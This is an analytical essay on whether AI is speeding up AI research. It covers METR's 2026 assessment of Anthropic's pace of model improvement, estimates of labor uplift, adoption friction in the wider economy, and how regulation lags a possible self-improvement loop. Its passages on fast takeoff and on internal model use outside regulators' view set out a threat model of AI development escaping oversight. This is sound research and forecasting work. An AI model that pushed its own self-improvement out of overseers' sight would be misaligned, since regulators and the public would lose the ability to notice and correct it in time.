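Lewis's objection, that no measure of AI capability has equal units, is more fundamental than any doubt about data or causes. If going from 130 to 135 on the ECI is not the same gain in capability as going from 145 to 150, a rise of 15 points a year is not necessarily faster progress than a rise of 8. The time horizon has the same problem. If it grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 over equal periods, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings, and the data don't show which measure is right.

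Lewis compares the ECI to an IQ score, where the intervals between scores come from the assumptions of the statistical model. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it appears. Developers train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, and researchers build new benchmarks around what models can nearly do, so the 2024 break could be an artifact that both measures share. Loss precisely measures how well a model predicts text, but switching to it does not solve the problem, because equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in capability.

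Some conclusions hold despite this objection. A model that scores higher on a broad set of tests is very probably better, even if no one can say by how much. The dates on which models pass a fixed level also don't depend on the units. If one company took six months to get from one level to another and its rival took twelve, the first company was faster over that stretch on any scale.

A sharp break in the rate of progress also largely survives a change of scale. The level of capability is the same just before and just after the break, so smoothly stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same number. A rate that suddenly doubles on one scale therefore doubles on every smooth rescaling of it. Real estimates are less secure because analysts use years of data on each side, and the choice of scale matters over periods that long. It is still hard to produce a sudden twofold change just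 by choosing different units, unless the tests themselves changed at that point.

Gradual steepening is the conclusion that depends on the choice of scale, since a suitable scale can turn it into a straight line or even a slowdown. This is awkward for the three-cause test, because a feedback loop would produce gradual steepening. The problem matters in practice, since Nguyen and Fithian's results on task difficulty suggest that a time-horizon trend that looks straight in doublings may steepen when measured by difficulty.

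Measuring progress in effective compute avoids much of this problem. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled, whether or not the loss scale has equal units. Researchers could look for a feedback loop by checking whether the factor by which efficiency grows each year keeps rising while staff and chips grow at a steady rate. They would need companies to publish the training compute for each model and the size of their research staff.

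## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies rarely let outsiders see the compute and staff figures needed to test for a feedback loop. Anthropic made a partial exception in 2026 by giving METR access to internal data on its research. In an assessment published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust.

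### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks, until October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

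METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything not already public. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized the redactions.

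The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn from the details how to go faster. This is plausible, since a record of which methods had worked would help a competitor, but the same record would also be the best evidence of what caused the speed-up.

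Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is called the pace multiplier, and the team would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### The AECI trend

The main evidence that METR could publish is the trend in Anthropic's AECI scores. In METR's main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

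If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. A sudden break should still appear after a smooth change of scale, but METR's fit covers nineteen months before the break and about a year after it, long enough for the choice of scale to matter a great deal.

METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could plot unreleased models alongside released ones. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that, on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The recent internal models score too high to fit that explanation.

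A jump combined with a smaller change in slope still fits the data, as in dprkay's redrawn chart, where the later slope is 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that the multiplier was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same pretrained models, so they add less evidence than two independent points would.

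The jump may have come from a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute than its trend implied, progress could slow again as compute returns to that trend. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 with unusually little compute.

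METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility for Mythos Preview, that Anthropic tunes more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate AECI. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so further gains are hard to measure.

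### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, a subjective judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

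The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace today without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

This difference helps explain Anthropic's statements. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models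 was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has now crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's policy defines this as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. METR's central estimate meets that definition but would not meet a stricter one requiring progress to be twice as fast as it would be today without AI.

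### A late gain from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research explains the break at all. Anthropic's break, like OpenAI's in 2024, roughly doubled the pace. Nobody credited coding agents for the earlier one, which came with reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, because agents were not yet good enough. If AI had given the frontier a second doubling, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, and Anthropic has taken OpenAI's place at the front. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break should not be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

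Some of METR's findings fit this well. A multiplier of only 1.4 across all developers is roughly what one would expect if one company were catching up, and METR gives other factors a large role at the time of the break. The finding about training compute does not necessarily count against this, since a company can move compute from pretraining into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. But METR saw compute figures for each type of training, so it was in a good position to notice such a shift.

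One difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The gain would therefore have to come from expanding this kind of training rather than starting it.

The earlier rate of progress is a bigger difficulty. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025, which is as fast as the overall ECI frontier rose after the 2024 break. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, which they may not be, Anthropic was already moving at the faster pace and then sped up again. But nostalgebraist, using the ordinary ECI, finds that Anthropic's earlier pace was only a bit above OpenAI's pace before 2024. The two readings disagree mostly about how fast Anthropic was improving before its break, and METR suspects that an unusually slow stretch in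 that period might exaggerate the change.

Public scores show that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, but they can't establish the cause, because both explanations predict the same speed-up at about the same time. Their predictions should differ later. Gains from moving compute into reinforcement learning have to end at some point, and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If AI is the main cause, the trend should keep getting steeper as the models improve. OpenAI provides another test, since its researchers also use AI agents heavily. If agents are as useful there as METR believes they are at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should show a second speed-up on the ECI, in addition to the one in 2024.

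Both accounts could also be right about different periods. Reinforcement learning may have caused the break in 2025, and AI's help may have caused most of the faster pace a year later. METR's own view is close to this, and it deserves some weight because METR saw the estimates of algorithmic progress, which are more direct evidence than benchmark scores.

Davidson argues that the acceleration would strengthen the case for a fast takeoff even if AI contributed little labor to it. Ordinary research effort would then have produced more progress than expected, so the last stage of the loop, from research effort to better AI, would be stronger than it looked. He considers this only a small update, because he thinks AI's labor caused most of the acceleration.

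### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra argues that a doubled pace means AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. This speedup, called labor uplift, is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now achieve with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift means the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. The extra speed would have to apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding.

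Cotra's calculation has three steps. The first assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Progress in effective compute comes partly from compute and partly from software, so if only software speeds up, it has to speed up by more than the total does. If software used to supply a share s of progress, a pace multiplier of M requires software to improve faster by this factor:

software speed-up = 1 + (M − 1) / s

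If the pace doubled, this gives 3 if software's share is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, matching Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step assumes a Cobb-Douglas model that gives equal weight to researchers' labor and computing power for experiments, and lets each partly replace the other. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of that computing power. If AI adds only labor, the labor has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

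The table applies these two steps to METR's range, with software's share at a half.

| Pace multiplier due to AI | Software speed-up | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.8 (80% of the acceleration in a doubled pace) | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR's plausible multipliers therefore correspond to a tenfold range of labor uplift. Even the second-lowest row would have surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

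The third step assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. AI must therefore provide more and more uplift to keep the pace doubled. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about tenfold, though it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

As a rough calculation of how much this last step could add, suppose that software efficiency used to triple each year, and that each doubling of efficiency makes further gains twice as hard to find. After six months at twice the old rate, software would be 1.7 times as efficient as on the old trend. Keeping up the pace would then take 1.7 times as much research output and three times as much labor, so an uplift of 4 would have to rise to 12. With a threefold software speed-up, the uplift would have to rise from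 9 to about 80 over the same six months. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that. If the rest of the chain is right, AI's contribution is toward the lower end of Cotra's range, or it became this large only recently, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than this example assumes.

The second step is the most doubtful, because a square root is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments is 1. At 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double research output, so a threefold speed-up would be impossible. Davidson thinks the strongest bottleneck views he has seen from economists must be wrong, because extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in computing power. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of experiments will slow progress somewhat later.

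Davidson's inference depends on AI having caused the speed-up. Someone confident that experiments are a severe bottleneck could take the same data as evidence that something else, such as reinforcement learning, caused it.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to the tenfold from the calculation. The figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A few very high votes can greatly raise an average like this. If nine people voted for threefold and one for a hundredfold, the mean would be nearly thirteenfold.

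### Code, delegated work and completed tasks

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

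The result depends on how much coding matters to research. In a Cobb-Douglas model where coding has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code doubles research output. If the new lines are worth half as much as the old ones, output rises by about 60%. Neither increase is close to tenfold, though AI can also help researchers with work other than coding.

Anthropic's narrower tests show much larger gains. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another internal test measures how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task suits AI well because the model can measure the result of every attempt. It is only one part of training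 a model, so a 52-fold gain on it is consistent with a pace multiplier of two.

The share of work that AI does with little supervision is a more direct measure of automation. By Anthropic's figures, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% required no staff time and the rest took as long as before, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. An uplift near tenfold would therefore have to come mostly from the other 74%, which people still direct more closely. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

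OpenAI reports success rates instead. It estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, the trend could understate progress if they hand over harder work as the agents improve, or overstate it if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

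Doubling an agent's success rate can make delegation much more useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At a 23% success rate, the average time is about 2.8 hours, so delegation hardly helps. At 46%, it is about 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent. The gain is larger if failed attempts are still partly useful, and smaller if researchers miss some of the failures.

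Cost may limit how much companies can use AI for research. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, its researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their spending on AI between July 10 and August 15, to $7,500 a day. Three more doublings would bring this to $60,000 a day. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, the company could not let spending double every five weeks for long.

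### Self-reports and controlled trials

METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of staff opinion before, in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

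METR's doubts about surveys come partly from its own experiment. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The models in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate AI's effect in late 2026. But the trial is still a reason to doubt self-reports, because the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

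METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but did not trust the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too small. If half of all developers worked twice as fast with AI and refused to join, while the other half gained 10%, the trial would find a gain of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. It also could not reliably measure the time spent on each task by developers who ran several agents at once.

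The same difficulties would affect a trial at Anthropic, where few researchers would want to give up AI for weeks. METR's later pilot study avoided refusals because everyone in it used AI. Its 1.8-fold speed-up is therefore only the gain from a newer model on one task, and the total uplift over working without AI could be much larger. A company could run the same kind of trial on its own research by giving some teams each new model a few weeks before the others.

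## Adoption friction in the wider economy

AI has changed most businesses far less than it has changed Anthropic. This is partly due to adoption friction, meaning anything that delays the use of an AI capability after it exists. Central projections of AI's economic effect assume a great deal of this friction, but AI companies, where the self-improvement loop would run, face much less of it.

### From a capability to a changed industry

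Even if a new model can judge insurance claims as well as an experienced adjuster, an insurer can't use it until someone connects it to the policy records and the payment system, which may be decades old. AI companies have begun to do some of this integration work themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, give the example of OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized advice about pesticides.

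The insurer also has to measure how often the model makes serious mistakes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 claims in a row without one. If its staff can check 500 claims a week, that takes more than a year. Testing the model on old claims would be quicker, but adjusters' recorded decisions were sometimes wrong, and fraudsters change their methods. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, so faster AI progress can force the insurer to start counting again. The run without a serious mistake has to be even longer where a rare mistake can kill someone, as with self-driving cars and hospital tools for detecting sepsis, two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples discussed in Prospect magazine.

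Liability also slows adoption. If the model wrongly refuses a claim, the customer will sue the insurer, which may not be able to recover its losses from the AI company. The insurer's lawyers will probably want an employee to approve every refusal, and the insurer can then refuse claims only as fast as its employees can read them.

The largest gains usually come from reorganizing the work. An insurer can save some time by giving each adjuster an AI assistant. It could save much more by using AI to pay simple claims within minutes and keeping its adjusters for disputes, but it would first have to pay for new procedures, retrained staff and better records. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of electricity in factories. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor, which changed little. The big gains came decades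 later, when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. Some changes also require many organizations to act together, which can take even longer. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much projections depend on these delays. If AI can do 40% of the economy's tasks and saves a quarter of the cost of each, full adoption over ten years would raise productivity by roughly 1% a year. If firms adopt the same AI for only a tenth of those tasks, the gain is about 0.1% a year. Published estimates for the coming decade differ by nearly as much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's estimate, in a reply to him, of 0.7.

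### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base a general forecast on these delays. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They describe a technology as going through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, each with its own speed limit. The law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal research, where a new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

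Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they called it strange that interest in the essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It is therefore a central projection of AI's effects on society and does not include an estimate of how likely outcomes far from the median are.

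Their position on self-improvement has become more conditional. The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff, and in September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

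Narayanan restated the case in September 2026, in response to Anthropic's chart showing how much of its work AI does. He argued that staff can delegate a task without fully automating it, that automated tasks need not add up to an automated process, and that an automated process need not bring faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Even if self-improvement happened, he thinks it would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because "the bottlenecks are external".

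### Weak links

Economists have a formal version of this argument. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Deciding what to compute is a weak link, meaning a task that production needs and that more of everything else can't make up for.

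In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the same condition under which a shortage of chips would hold back AI research. Suppose AI makes unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Their formula then implies that total output is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026). With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by only about 2%. The blog also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double output, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists don't know precisely. The formula also assumes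 that the replaced workers stay idle, and output would rise further if some of them moved to work that AI can't do.

Jones and Tonetti then give the economy its own feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth becomes hyperbolic, but income doesn't reach infinity until around 2060, because the last weak links must be automated before that can happen. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between the two groups.

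The figures are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each year. A more serious limitation is that both versions, even the fast one, base their speed on history, so they are of limited use for predicting what happens once AI research has compressed ten years of progress into one. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their result with the model by Davidson and others, in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks.

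Weak links can also leave room for enormous growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight is the final weak link, and that it would still hold back the economy if AI did the other 99% of the work. But if everyone moved into oversight and could do it well, output could rise about a hundredfold before reaching that limit.

### Business use and jobs in 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. The share that had used it in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023, when the question began, to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then extended the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows that the figure under the new wording rose from 17.3%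 in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The next figures may not be comparable, because an executive order has made the bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates a rate of 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees, about twice the rate for those with five to nine. Most businesses are small, so counting each one equally makes AI look rarer than it is for workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024.

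These figures count the firms that use AI, not how much they use it. A clinic that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its work. In early October, 27.6% of health care businesses reported using AI, more than the average, even though health care is a standard example of slow adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) also covers how much AI is used. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

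The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 5.4% had reported a change even though only about 5% were using AI. Some answers are therefore probably noise, and a small real effect would be hard to detect.

Total employment figures can also hide losses in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November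 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, so something other than AI may explain part of the gaps in the other two studies.

### Why the loop waits less

An insurer has to decide whether to trust another company's AI product. An AI company makes the models it uses, so it doesn't need a customer's consent, and its researchers can start using a new model before the public can. They already know how to work with models and can change the company's code and tools to suit the new one.

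Mistakes also do less damage at an AI company. When an agent ruins an experiment, the company usually loses some computing time and a few hours of a researcher's work. It can therefore use a model that fails half the time, provided someone notices the failures. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with little supervision rose by 25 percentage points in five months, while the share of US businesses using AI at all rose by about seven points in nearly eleven months. The two figures measure different things, but they give some idea of how much faster a laboratory can change its own work.

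Laboratories have weak links of their own, such as research judgment and experiments that need many chips. Narayanan's word "external" therefore covers two kinds of bottleneck. Some, such as hospital procedures and insurance law, lie outside both the model and the AI company, and the loop can continue without them. Others, such as a shortage of chips, lie outside the model but would directly affect the loop.

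### Where the loop depends on the economy

Customers help pay for AI companies' chips. With another year of fourfold growth, Anthropic's spending on compute would reach about $160 billion a year, roughly half a percent of US output. Customers could plausibly cover that even if the economy had barely changed, especially if investors paid part of it in advance. A second such year would bring the spending to about 2% of output, and Anthropic's competitors want similar amounts. Slow adoption could therefore stop hardware growth within a few years. It would matter much less to a software loop that finishes in a year or two on existing chips, though the company would still have to pay for those chips and would lose revenue if it moved them from serving customers to running AI researchers.

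AI progress is also linked to the wider economy through data. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argues that each round of AI progress will have to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. Progress so far does not fit this well, since METR's time horizon has been doubling every few months while most US businesses reported no use of AI. But models can practice checkable software tasks like METR's without customers, whereas a model learning to negotiate a contract or nurse a patient may need records of people doing that work.

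*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work produces the data that machines learn from. The more machines do a task, the more data they produce and the better they get at it. If data from some sectors are useful mainly to one another, those sectors can automate quickly as a core while people still do most of the work elsewhere. AI research seems well suited to being such a core, since its code, experiments and results are already on computers. In the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks more and more slowly, partly because labor remains cheaper than computing power for some tasks that machines could do.

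How far the core's progress spreads depends on whether AI systems' skills transfer to other work. Second Thoughts mentions the suggestion that a superhuman programmer would have developed general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work with little feedback. The shortage of real-world data would then matter less. Without that transfer, a fast self-improvement loop might produce systems that are superhuman at AI research but mediocre at much else.

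Some physical work takes a minimum amount of time. For example, a drug trial that follows each patient for a year lasts at least a year. Better AI might choose better drugs and so waste fewer trials, but it can't shorten the follow-up. Chip factories are also slow to build, but that would hold back the two chip loops much more than the software loop.

### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

A fast takeoff in AI capability could happen well before a fast takeoff in economic effect, in which output or the way most people work changes just as abruptly. If AI made ten years of progress in one year while business use kept rising at its 2026 rate, only about a third of US businesses would be using AI for anything at the end of that year. GDP growth might still be near 2%, and most people would have the same jobs as before, while a few companies had systems better than any human researcher.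 Late 2026 has a mild version of this, with AI solving famous open problems in mathematics while nearly all businesses report no change in employment.

Such a gap might not last long. Very capable AI could do much of the integration work, plan a firm's reorganization, or run new firms that have no old procedures to replace. It would help less with liability, or where the only way to find rare mistakes is to wait for them.

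The gap would also affect how much warning people get, because economic statistics could look ordinary until after the main advances in AI had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks, like benefits, arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, which gives society time to respond. But a company that uses its own system internally has already deployed it, and a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for an industry to reorganize. Jones thinks weak links may speed up the risks while they slow the benefits, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can cause great harm.

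Slow AI adoption is weak evidence against a fast self-improvement loop, because we should expect most businesses to change slowly whether or not such a loop is coming. Suppose someone gives a fast loop a 20% chance, and thinks adoption this slow would be 80% likely if one were coming and 95% likely if it weren't. The adoption figures should then lower their estimate from 20% to about 17%.

Slow adoption is stronger evidence against a fast takeoff if its cause is poor work by the models, since unreliable models would slow an AI laboratory too. Software teams are the best place to check for this, because they have the skills to use AI and can test much of what it produces. Narayanan's observation that such teams ship only moderately faster, even with AI writing nearly all their code, is therefore stronger evidence than anything in the Census survey. His observation is hard to reconcile with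 METR's estimate that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, unless AI research benefits more from AI than ordinary software work does.

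## Regulation and deliberate slowdowns

Even if slow adoption by customers doesn't hold back the software loop, governments or AI companies could. Central projections mostly assume that AI will change slowly enough for a legislature to notice a problem, pass a law while it still matters, and correct it later. In the fast scenario, by the time a law takes effect, the models its drafters had in mind are obsolete and companies have already made the most important decisions.

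### How far AI moves while a law is made

Suppose a law takes two years from first proposal to enforcement. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow in that time, starting from 27 hours in November 2026. The last row uses the earlier example in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
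| 7 months | 11-fold | 290 hours (seven weeks of work) |
| 3.6 months | 100-fold | 2,700 hours (16 months of work) |
| 3.6 months, then shrinking | 1,400-fold | 37,000 hours (19 years of work) |

The first two rows are both ordinary extrapolations without any growing feedback, and differ only in which years of data they use. The assumption that rules will arrive in time was fairly safe under the trend METR measured in early 2025, but it is much less safe under the recent trend, even for someone who doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

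Regulation can take longer than two years. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out in comments on a proposed federal framework for AI. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10,000-fold in four years.

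How quickly a law goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A rule for models above a certain test score may soon apply to every model on the market, while a rule that gives inspectors access to a company's research depends much less on what the models can do. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, European Union lawmakers scrambled in 2023 to make their draft AI Act cover generative models, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

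Legal scholars call this lag the "pacing problem". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating now and build the capacity to regulate competently later. This approach suits a government that doesn't know which forecast to believe, but only if it has that capacity before progress accelerates.

### Rules on AI used inside laboratories

The software loop runs on models that companies use in their own research, often before releasing them, so a law that applies to products on the market can miss the loop entirely. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures companies must report. They cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose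 AI.

A company could therefore comply fully without telling a regulator how much of its research AI does or how fast its training methods are improving. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of these figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven. They want companies to send standardized reports to governments and outside auditors, including how they decide to use an internal AI system more widely and what incidents such systems cause.

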